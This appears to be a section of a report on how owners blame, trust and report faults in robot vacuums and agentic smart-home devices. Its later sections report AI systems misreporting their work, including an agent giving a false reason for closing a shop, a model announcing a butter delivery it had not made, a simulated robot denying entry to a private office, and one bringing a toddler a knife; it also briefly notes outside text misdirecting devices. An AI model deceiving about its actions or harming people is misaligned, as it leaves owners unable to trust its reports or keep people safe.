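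### Blaming the machine and its maker

When a device does something wrong, who the owner blames could affect whom they complain to. Gray and colleagues' survey suggests that some owners might blame a vacuum because it seems able to plan, and those owners could then not hold the company responsible.

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested whether people blame an AI more when they see it as having more of a mind. The paper reports three studies with written scenarios. None involved a household robot, though one involved a video service used by a small child. In the first study, 180 people each read about three incidents, such as photo software labelling African Americans as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind the AI had from 1 to 7, then divided 100 per cent of the responsibility between the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived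 mind, people gave the AI 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company 3.0 points less.

That was only a correlation, so Joo then varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. Some of the 163 people in the second study read about Tay, an AI that allocated vaccines and was described as a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked hiking. In the third study, the AI was Tony, which showed a violent cartoon to a three-year-old and was described as playing the guitar and being able to "make intentional decisions". The comparison groups read about an AI without such a description.

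| Study | How people assigned blame | Effect of more perceived mind on blame for the AI | Effect on blame for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (180 people) | Divided a fixed 100% | Higher | Lower |
| Second (163 people) | Rated each party separately | Higher | No reliable change |
| Third (101 people) | Divided a fixed 100% | Higher | Lower |

Perceiving a mind in the AI made people blame it more every time, but made them blame the company less only when they had to divide a fixed total of blame. Part of the reason is that giving the AI ten more points out of 100 leaves ten fewer for the other parties combined. This doesn't explain why the company in particular received less blame. Joo suggests it is because a company's role is vaguer than a programmer's.

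The evidence from the third study is also weaker than it looks, because its p-values (0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company) came from one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the expected direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would roughly double both values and put them above the usual threshold of 0.05. In all three studies, participants blamed even an AI with a name and hobbies less than they blamed the people and organisations involved.

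Outside an experiment, people don't have to make blame add up to 100. An owner can shout at the vacuum and also write an angry email to the company. A fixed total is more realistic when something is limited, as when a court divides damages or an owner has the energy for only one complaint.

Two more experiments support the idea that people can blame a machine without excusing its makers. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024), participants sorted photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous with the help of an AI app, then read a story in which they trusted the app's advice and poisoned a friend. In the second experiment, 501 people rated the blame for each party separately, and those who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (a correlation of 0.63).

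Seeing a mind in the app had almost no direct connection with blaming it (0.01). People who thought it had a mind of its own were more likely to say it was responsible for its actions (0.37), and those who said that tended to blame it more (0.30). Leichtmann and colleagues conclude that perceived mind matters only indirectly. By contrast, Joo's studies found clear effects, perhaps because Tay and Tony seem much more like characters people can blame than an app that labels mushrooms does.

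The mushroom experiments also tested whether explanations change blame. In the first, with 410 participants, some people saw which parts of each photograph had influenced the app, along with similar example pictures. They blamed the AI slightly less (3.72 out of 7) than people who saw no explanation (4.15). The second experiment tested three kinds of explanation separately, and none made a reliable difference. A maker therefore can't count on an explanation to change whom owners blame.

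### When people blame themselves

Owners often blame themselves rather than the machine or the company. Most people in the Florida telephone survey about equipment malfunctions blamed themselves. Participants in Leichtmann and colleagues' second group blamed themselves about as much as the AI, and more than the developers. Those who thought they could have spotted the app's mistake blamed themselves somewhat more.

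Giving people control can increase the blame they receive. In Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues' *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024), people wanted the option of taking over from an AI even when the AI was more efficient and the option cost extra. But observers held a person more responsible for the AI's mistakes if that person could in theory have taken over, even when there was no time to act, as in a self-driving car crash.

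Nearly every connected vacuum has something like a manual mode, because its app has a stop button. If the vacuum spreads cat vomit across the hall while its owner is in a meeting, a partner may well ask why the owner didn't stop it. The experiments concerned how observers judge other people, so it is only a guess that owners would judge themselves the same way.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on self-blame. Across four studies, about 1,800 people read about a two-member team processing bank loans. The second member was either another person or an AI. Something had gone wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and it was unclear from the story which member had caused it.

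People assigned more responsibility to the human when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people blamed the machine whenever they could. In the first study, participants imagined being that human and rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points across the four studies.

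Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as less free to choose because it works within limits that people have set, so they expect the human to question or overrule it. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for the effect, but perceived mind did not. The 602 people in the autonomy study were judging someone else, so applying this explanation to self-blame is an inference, though a fairly small one, because another of the studies found effects of similar size whether people judged themselves or someone else.

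The two sets of studies made different comparisons, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Joo's. One set compared Tay and Tony with an AI that had no personality, and the other compared the bank's AI with a human colleague. An owner could think that a vacuum plans its route and blame it a little for a bad plan, yet take most of the responsibility because they set the schedule and left the sock on the floor. A loan team also differs greatly from a household, because a bank employee, unlike a vacuum's owner, has a duty to check the work.

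Makers may unintentionally encourage owners to blame themselves. An error message that tells the owner to clear the floor and start again implies that clutter caused the breakdown, which is sometimes true. But if the real cause is a worn bumper switch, the owner will tidy up more carefully, feel slightly guilty and never mention the breakdown to anyone. *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes* (Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues, 2024) gives makers another reason to be careful, citing earlier work in which people trusted a robot less after hearing that its failure was their fault.

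### What product reviews reveal about faults

Reviews on shopping websites are the largest public record of what goes wrong with household robots. In *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn about Domestic Robot Failures*, Honig and colleagues (2022) sorted the failures described in 10,072 Amazon reviews of small domestic robots into 12 types and three broad categories (technical, interaction and service failures).

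Technical failures harmed customers' experience more than other kinds of failure did. The worst and most commonly reported problems were robots that didn't complete their task or didn't last. Customers seemed more forgiving of machines that were awkward to use. That makes sense for a vacuum, since its owner mainly wants a clean floor, but it also means star ratings are a poor guide to problems such as a confusing mute button.

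A review can mention a fault without complaining about it. "He gets stuck under the sofa now and then, but we love him" mentions one in passing, and might come with five stars. "Gets stuck under the sofa. Returned it" is a complaint about the same fault. Counting every mention is a better way to learn which faults occur, though complaints better show which ones people mind. If fondness has any effect here, it may turn complaints into passing comments, which a maker who looks only at star ratings will miss.

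Deciding what counts as a failure is difficult because, as Cameron and colleagues point out, it depends on the setting, what people want from the robot and how they perceive it. They also describe a distinction between a failure and the fault that causes it, though engineers don't all draw it in the same way. If dust on a vacuum's sensor makes it miss its dock, the dust is the fault and the missed dock is the failure. Owners see failures, so even a very good review will usually leave the maker to work out the cause.

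*Perceived Failure Severity of Domestic Robots* (2025) looks at how bad a failure seems rather than its type. It applied RoBERTa, a language model that can classify text, to 8,306 robot vacuum reviews that people had already coded. The study's subtitle calls this sentiment analysis, which means judging how positive or negative the writing is. Sentiment is a reasonable guide to how upset a customer is but a poor guide to danger. An angry review about dog hair could easily score as more severe than a cheerful one mentioning that the battery gets rather hot.

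Reviews have other biases that no language model can remove:

- Most buyers never write one, and those who do may be unusually pleased or unusually angry.
- People often write soon after buying, before parts have had time to wear out.
- The person who chose the robot may write the review, while someone else in the household has to rescue it.
- Nobody can review a fault that they haven't noticed, such as a microphone that stays on after someone presses mute.

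We also don't know how many of the robots worked, so if 300 reviews mention a broken wheel, we can't tell whether that is a common fault or a rare one in a very popular model.

### How faults could go unreported

Before a maker hears about a fault from an owner, several things have to happen in turn. Someone has to notice the odd behaviour, see it as a fault, trace it to the product and then take the trouble to report it. The following illustration gives each step an invented probability:

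| Step | Chance, once the earlier steps have happened | Faults remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 0.6 | 600 |
| They see it as a fault | 0.5 | 300 |
| They trace it to the product, not to themselves or their home | 0.7 | 210 |
| They report it | 0.1 | 21 |

Multiplying the chances gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021, or 21 reports for every 1,000 faults.

The way an owner explains a machine's behaviour could affect every step from noticing a fault to reporting it. An owner who thinks the vacuum knows what it is doing may check it less, and so notice less. One who notices a missed dock may put it down to stubbornness and never think of it as a fault. Someone who recognises a fault may blame themselves. An owner who blames the product may still not report it, because they are fond of the vacuum, or are cross with it and don't think about the company.

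Researchers have tested the effects on trust, attention and blame, though mostly outside homes. Nobody appears to have tested whether seeing a mind in a machine makes people less likely to recognise or report a fault. Leichtmann and colleagues left it to future work to test whether people who blame developers would take action against the company.

Some of the invented numbers may be too high. In the Florida survey, only 24 per cent of people blamed the machine. If we use 0.24 instead of 0.7 for tracing the fault to the product, the total falls from 21 reports to about seven.

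For a common fault, even seven reports per 1,000 may be enough, because a maker with 100,000 affected vacuums would still receive about 700. Rare faults are more likely to go entirely unreported. Suppose a fault occurs once in each of 50 homes and the owners act independently. With the original numbers, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.979⁵⁰, or about 35 per cent. With the Florida figure, it is about 70 per cent.

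Opposite effects could also cancel out. Suppose owners who treat their vacuum as a character watch it more, which raises the chance of noticing a fault from 0.6 to 0.7. Suppose they also excuse more of what they see, which lowers the chance of recognising it as a fault from 0.5 to 0.4. They would then make about 20 reports per 1,000 faults instead of 21. Researchers who counted only reports would conclude that seeing the vacuum as a character made no difference, even though it changed two of the four steps.

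The last step has the most room for improvement. Reports would rise from 21 to 35 if owners noticed every fault, but they would double to 42 if owners reported 20 per cent of the faults they traced to the product, instead of 10 per cent. Adding a button to the app for reporting problems might achieve that more easily than persuading people to watch their vacuums.

A connected vacuum can also send error codes to its maker without the owner's help, but only for failures it can detect, such as a jammed brush. It sends no code when it cleans the wrong room without registering an error, or when its owner always shuts the bathroom door to keep it from getting stuck there.

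### Where an owner can send a report

For most faults, the obvious place to complain is the maker or the shop. In the European Union, the seller is normally responsible for putting right a defect under the legal guarantee, which lasts at least two years. Official channels exist as well, but they cover only certain kinds of problem. As of December 2026, the main ones for a household device are these:

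| Channel | What it covers | Who reports |
|---|---|---|
| SaferProducts.gov (United States) | Injury, illness or death linked to a product, or a risk of them | Anyone, including owners |
| Safety Gate (European Union) | Products that may endanger consumers' health or safety | Owners through a public website, companies through a separate one |
| Cyber Resilience Act reporting (European Union) | Security weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents | Makers |

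Owners in the US can describe a product and the harm or risk it poses on SaferProducts.gov, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission runs. If the report meets the commission's requirements, the commission sends it to the manufacturer, which can comment before the report appears in a public database. Companies must also tell the commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A complaint sent only to the company can therefore still lead to a report to the commission, if somebody there recognises that it may point to such a defect.

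In the EU, the General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024. Consumers can report a potentially dangerous product to the European Commission through the Safety Gate website, and the Commission passes the information to national authorities. If a product causes a death or a serious injury, its maker must notify the authorities without undue delay. The regulation also recognises that a product's ability to learn and change can affect its safety.

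The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital parts, including connected vacuums and speakers. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of an actively exploited weakness or a severe security incident has had 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Most of the Act's other requirements apply only from 11 December 2027, including the requirement that makers give users a single point of contact for reporting weaknesses. Until then, an owner who suspects that someone has hacked a device depends largely on whatever support the maker offers.

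Suppose a robot vacuum starts up at three in the morning, drives to the bedroom door, waits a minute and goes back to its dock. Nobody is hurt, and the family jokes that it is lonely. Normally only the maker's support line would take a report of this, and the person who answers may just suggest a reset. The report doesn't belong on SaferProducts.gov or Safety Gate unless someone could trip over the robot in the dark, and the event isn't obviously a security incident.

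But the same behaviour could have several causes. A software update might have changed the time zone, another member of the household might have set a schedule by mistake, or a stranger might be steering the robot, as happened to Daniel Swenson. The family can't choose the right channel without knowing the cause, and often only the maker has the records that would identify it. A reset could erase some of the evidence, so before trying one, the owner could write down the date and time, take a screenshot of the app's activity record and list of users, and send both to the maker with a plain description of what the robot did.

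## What changes when a home device plans and acts by itself

An agentic device chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal without anyone telling it each one. When a newer smart speaker of this kind turns the heating down at three in the morning, it may be doing what its owner once allowed, whereas if an early Roomba started up at that hour, something had gone wrong.

Most of what we know about such devices comes from their makers, press reports, tests in an office and computer simulations, and hardly any from research in homes.

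### What current devices do without asking

Alexa acted without being asked years before it ran on a large language model. Amazon's *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (2020) describes how Alexa could turn off the lights or adjust the thermostat when it had a "hunch" that the owner was out or asleep. Owners choose whether to allow this. According to Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches*, automatic actions are on once the owner finishes the set-up, but can then be turned off separately for lights, plugs and groups of devices.

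The newer Alexa+ runs on generative AI and does more. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says the assistant can learn a home's patterns, start a morning routine when it recognises a particular person, and warn that the garage door is unlocked. Amazon says owners can also create routines entirely by voice. *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* (Bonnett, 2026) gives the example of a routine that locks the door, turns off the lights and sets the thermostat to 68°F (20°C).

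Alexa also shops. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes Auto-Buy, which buys a product when it reaches a target price, and Scheduled Actions, which can fill a cart for the owner to review. MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026) reported that Amazon's agentic shopping reached Canada in November.

These actions need permission at different times:

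| What Alexa can do | When the owner gives permission |
|---|---|
| Turn off the lights on a hunch | Once, during set-up |
| Lock the door and lower the heating as part of a routine | Once, when describing the routine |
| Buy a product at a target price | Once, when setting the price |
| Fill a shopping cart on a schedule | Before each checkout |

Owners give most of these permissions once, perhaps months before the device acts on them. By then they may have forgotten doing so, and a partner who finds the lights off may never have known about the permission.

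Alexa+ can also work on a request in the background, such as by navigating websites, and report back when it finishes. Automated Home notes that it may offer only suggestions where it can't book directly. In July, Tate (2026) described a project codenamed Moonraker that would help the assistant handle tasks with several steps (*Amazon is reportedly working on a more powerful agentic Alexa assistant*).

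Google's equivalent, Gemini for Home, was still in early access in August 2026. Google's Gemini also interprets commands for the Matic robot vacuum, whose owner can say "clean this" while pointing at the floor. Davis (2026) reports in *Matic's Robot Vacuum Will See (and Hear) You Now* that the robot turns to face anyone who says its wake phrase. Remote servers interpret the command, although the robot itself appears to be listening and thinking.

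OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents that can shop and send email. They aren't home devices, but an owner who connects one to a smart-home account lets it control devices in the house. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, a host pointed out that an agent could do much more by coordinating every device in a home than by steering one robot.

Sometimes a person steers the robot. When the robotics company 1X opened orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it said owners could book an employee to guide NEO remotely through chores it hadn't learned. A guest watching NEO fold towels might not be able to tell whether a program or a stranger was controlling it.

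### One request on two devices

If an owner tells a command-based speaker to "keep the house comfortable and the bill low," the speaker plays a stock apology, because it can set a temperature but has no routine for weighing comfort against cost. The owner knows straight away that the request has failed.

An agentic device can act on requests that don't match a preset command. It sends the user's words to a language model, along with a description of the available tools, such as a thermostat, a weather forecast and a shopping account. The model's output specifies a tool and what to do with it. Other software carries out that step and sends the result back to the model, which then produces the next step.

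No maker's page describes this exact request, so the following is an illustration:

| Stage | What the device might do | How it could fail | What the owner would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Take "comfortable" to mean 20°C | The baby's room needs to be warmer | A confident reply |
| Plan | Lower the heating whenever the house is empty | It treats the house as empty because the owner's phone is out, but a grandparent is at home | Nothing, unless the device displays its plan |
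| Actions | Change the heating schedule and order draught strips | The thermostat misses the command, or the strips don't fit | An unchanged room or a useless parcel |
| Report | Say that the heating is on a cheaper schedule | The message describes a change that never happened | The same message as if it had worked |

Interpretation is difficult because turning the heating down saves money but makes the owner less comfortable. Suppose the owner prefers 21°C and saves 50 cents an evening for each degree below that. If being *d* degrees too cold feels as bad as losing *w* × *d*² dollars, the net benefit of turning the heating down is 0.5*d* − *wd*², which is greatest when *d* = 0.25/*w*. The best setting is therefore 20°C for an owner with a *w* of 0.25, and 16°C for one who minds the cold less and has a *w* of 0.05.

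The owner's sentence doesn't include *w*, which is how much the owner minds the cold. A language model wouldn't normally do this calculation, but any temperature it picks implies some value for *w*. People who live together have usually learned how much the others mind the cold.

The actions stage adds a risk, because outside text, such as a web page or an email, can misdirect a device that reads it.

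A device's report of what it did may be the hardest stage to check. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems in real settings, has a shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Luna said the shop was closing at weekends to give the team a break. But the company's founders told Latent Space that Luna had scheduled people to work, then lost track of its scheduling tools. If an owner asks why the bedroom is cold, a home device could similarly give a plausible explanation that has little to do with the cause.

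### Which attributions help an owner predict the device

People can predict much more about an agentic device by attributing a goal to it than by using a simple account of its mechanism. If the heating drops, the blinds close and the dishwasher starts at midnight, "it's trying to cut the bill" explains all three, while no one-sentence rule about the mechanism does. The owner can also predict that if they turn the heating up, the device may turn it down again tomorrow. They would do better to change the goal, for example by saying that the bedroom must never fall below 19°C.

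The owner might also assume that the device is loyal. That assumption is of little use, because the owner can't tell from a device's goal whose interests it serves. Amazon makes Alexa and also sells many of the products that Alexa recommends. This doesn't show that the recommendations are biased, but an owner's belief that Alexa wants the best for them is a poor reason not to compare prices.

The owner also cannot assume that the device shares their common sense. Andon Labs tested this in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) by having six language models steer a wheeled robot, built on an iRobot base, around an office. The models chose actions such as driving, taking a photo, looking at a map or sending a message. The full task was to "pass the butter", which meant collecting it, delivering it and returning to the charging dock. Each model had five tries at this and at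 each of five smaller tasks. Three people also did the tasks remotely, using the same tools and without knowing the layout.

The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people averaged 95 per cent. Some of the widest gaps involved things people hardly think of as skills. In one task, the person expecting the butter had left their desk. The models detected this in none of the 30 runs, while all the human operators noticed. In another, the robot had to wait until someone had taken the butter. The models did this in three of 30 runs, compared with 67 per cent for people. One model issued a message that it had delivered the butter and set off for the dock six seconds later.

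The robot also drove down stairs until the researchers told the model that it had wheels. Even then, one model drove off the edge when it moved closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning. A bystander who thought "It's trying to warn us" would have been right about the goal, but that would have given them no reason to expect the fall.

These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones are much more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to a device on sale now. But there is still a gap between what models say and what they do when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations.

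In one situation, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In another, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these aren't the rates to expect at home. But the results suggest that an owner can't judge a robot by talking to it, because it might explain why nobody should give a toddler a knife and still bring one.

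### Distressed-sounding text from a stranded robot

While Andon Labs was still developing its tests, the charging dock stopped working as the robot's battery ran low. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling the robot, kept receiving the same instruction to dock. At first it replied sensibly, reporting that docking had timed out and recommending a check that the dock had power and that nothing blocked the robot's view of it.

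After about twenty more failures, the text had become very strange. It included "SYSTEM HAS ACHIEVED CONSCIOUSNESS AND CHOSEN CHAOS", notes from a therapy session about "docking anxiety", and a musical about failing to dock.

People read this text in different ways. Futurism's *Robot Meltdown* called it a "full-blown 'existential crisis'", and eWeek's *When Robots Panic* (2025) reported that the robot had "panicked about death". Tom's Guide's *Office robot fails a simple task* treated it as comedy and compared the jokes to Robin Williams. A Latent Space host, whose Roomba often gets caught on dog toys, joked that a language model inside it would be "so sad".

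The text is weak evidence that anything felt distress. A language model can write despairing lines or show tunes because its training text contains many examples of both. When another model in the tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was asked to pass the butter, it replied with lines from the cartoon that inspired the task. Sharrock and colleagues also couldn't recreate the breakdown in newer models, though Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge.

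For an owner, the useful part was the advice in the first replies. Someone who felt sorry for the robot might try to comfort it, and someone who found it funny might share a screenshot, but neither response would fix the dock. A short message saying "no power at the dock" would be less memorable and more helpful. (All these reactions came from people reading or discussing a transcript, so we don't know how a family would respond to such messages from its own vacuum.)

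### Crediting goals and crediting feelings

An owner can credit an agentic device with goals, feelings, both or neither. Each combination makes a different mistake likely:

| | Doesn't credit it with feelings | Credits it with feelings |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't credit it with goals** | Leaves old permissions on and never asks what the device is working towards | Is kind to it and excuses its faults, but doesn't check its plans |
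| **Credits it with goals** | Assumes that its goals match their own, and checks less | Trusts it to mean well and hesitates to overrule or reset it |

Nobody seems to have sorted owners this way and measured their mistakes, so the table is an inference from research on trust, shutdown and connected devices. Its bottom right cell is the least certain. In Colombatto and colleagues' study, people who thought a language model could feel tended to follow its advice less, which suggests that attributing feelings to a machine doesn't always increase trust.

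What we know about these devices best supports the view that they have goals but not feelings. An owner who takes this view can still make a serious mistake, such as recognizing that the device is trying to cut the energy bill but not asking how cold it will let the house get.

### Complaints about Google's speakers

Faults in Google's home assistants in 2026 showed how people react when a real system goes wrong. In August, Google fixed problems with Spotify requests, broadcast messages and light controls in Gemini for Home. But TechRadar's *A new Gemini for Home update is rolling out* reported that users were still criticising Google for "missing and broken features" that it hadn't fixed. At the end of October, *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini* (Diaz, 2026) described a large patch for an assistant that had "been struggling recently".

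These reports show that some faults lasted long enough to annoy people, but not how common they were. Unhappy users are more likely to post, and technology sites are more likely to write about a broken assistant than a working one.

Another fault shows how easily people attribute a breakdown to intention. In September, some Google Home devices stopped answering basic questions, according to *Irritating Google Home bug refuses to answer your basic questions* (Rao, 2026). One could define a federal holiday but couldn't say whether Columbus Day was one. Another still set timers and gave sports scores but didn't help with recipes. Some users suspected that Google was pushing them towards Gemini. At least two affected users seemed to be using the older Google Assistant, and Rao found no reports from Gemini for Home users.

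These users attributed the intention to Google, which is more reasonable than attributing it to the speaker, because companies have plans and sometimes want customers to upgrade. But Rao called the theory speculation, and a fault in one part of the service would explain the pattern at least as well. Even the headline implies intention by describing a bug that "refuses" to answer, when one of the devices had only said that it didn't understand.

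Posting in public helps because people who see that strangers have the same problem are less likely to blame themselves or their own speaker. But Google may not hear about a problem posted on Reddit.

### When old habits meet a new device

A speaker can start planning and acting by itself without looking any different. Roepel (2026), in *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus*, notes that Gemini works on devices released as long ago as 2016. An owner may therefore have used a speaker for ten years to set timers and play songs whose titles it sometimes misheard before an update gives it new abilities. Because the speaker looks the same, its appearance doesn't prompt the owner to revise their expectations of what it can do.

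No study appears to have followed households as their devices began to plan and act by themselves, so the effect on their habits has to be inferred. Roomba owners put up with quirks, worked around them and sometimes grew fond of them. Their tolerance did little harm when the quirk was getting stuck under the sofa. An owner who is equally tolerant of an agent that "gets muddled sometimes" could end up with a wrong purchase or an unlocked door.

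Greater harm from a mistake makes it worth checking for rarer failures. Suppose that a half-minute check would catch an unlocked door 80 per cent of the time, and that leaving the door unlocked overnight is as bad as losing 50 hours. By the same reasoning as for a vacuum's missed rooms, checking is worthwhile if the door stays unlocked more than about once in 4,800 nights. An owner can't learn a rate that low from experience, because even after a year without a problem they would know almost nothing about whether the lock was reliable enough for them to stop checking.

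Old habits can also help. Someone who always cleared the floor before running the vacuum may be just as careful to remove a saved credit card before letting an agent shop. But another owner may distrust all voice assistants after years of misheard commands, and give up features that would have worked well.

### Whether people feel that they caused the result

An owner who tells a speaker to "sort out the heating" sets off whatever the speaker does next, but may not feel responsible for it. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments on this feeling. They used intentional binding, an effect in which people perceive an action and its result as closer together in time when they feel they caused the result.

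In the second experiment, 50 people played a game. They pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost moved in that direction, gaining or losing points. In some rounds, the players chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. After each round, they estimated either the time between the key press and the voice or the time between the voice and the movement.

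Players underestimated the time between pressing the key and hearing the voice, which suggests they felt they had caused the voice. They didn't underestimate the time between the voice and the ghost's movement, even when they had chosen the direction. But when the researchers asked directly who had caused the movement, players mostly said they had if they had used an arrow key, and mostly said they hadn't if they had used the space bar.

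The first experiment, which used a plain square and an extra beep, also found no sign that people felt they had caused the final movement. But the researchers adjusted the time estimates for the true length of each interval, which probably centres the errors around zero. The results are therefore stronger evidence of a reduced sense of agency over the final movement than of no sense of agency.

A specific instruction such as "Set the heating to 20°C" resembles pressing the arrow key, while a broad goal such as "keep the house comfortable and the bill low" is closer to pressing the space bar. If the result applies to home devices, owners who give broad goals will be less likely to see themselves as the cause of a cold bedroom, and perhaps less likely to check on it. Didion and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to personal agents. The stakes are much lower in a game than in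 a home, and an agent doesn't choose at random. Nyilasy and colleagues' loan studies also give reason for doubt, since people in them took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI.

### Confirmations, action logs and undo

Didion and colleagues suggest adding some "friction" so that people stop and think about what they are asking a computer to do. The most familiar form is a confirmation, such as "Shall I order this for $40?" They cite 2016 research by Gould and colleagues, which found that briefly locking people out of a task encouraged them to check what they had entered, while longer lockouts encouraged them to switch to something else. A short pause before a purchase might likewise encourage the owner to check the order, but a long one could lead them to turn to another task.

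Asking too many questions also causes problems. In the butter tests, one model asked for clarification so often that it failed the full task three times, while another hardly waited for answers. At home, an owner who is constantly asked for approval may start saying yes without reading the requests. Research on false alarms and on automation that performs consistently suggests this is likely, but studies of how often owners read these requests seem to be lacking.

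A device might ask for approval 1,000 times a year, with mistakes in ten of those requests. An owner who reads one request in five will catch two mistakes on average. If the device asks only about payments and doors, it might ask 50 times, and those requests might contain five of the mistakes. An owner who reads four in five of them will catch four. The other five mistakes will go through unchecked, so asking less often works only if they are minor, such as turning on the wrong lamp.

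An action log lets the owner check afterwards what the device did. If the language model writes the log as a summary of its own actions, the log can repeat the model's errors, as when the simulated robot generated a false statement that it had not entered the office. A record from the thermostat or lock itself is better evidence of what happened. Owners also have to look at the log, and the smart speaker users whom Lau and colleagues interviewed looked at theirs mainly out of curiosity or for fun.

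People can undo a device's action only after they notice the problem, and they can't reverse every effect. An owner can restore the old heating schedule in a second, but the grandparent has already spent the night in a cold room. Being able to undo an action may also make people readier to approve it, since visitors in the Hertfordshire robot experiment considered whether they could reverse what the robot asked them to do. That readiness is sensible when the device is switching on a lamp or ordering shoes that can be returned. For unlocking the front door, the owner would do better to require approval every time, because someone could come in before the door is locked again.
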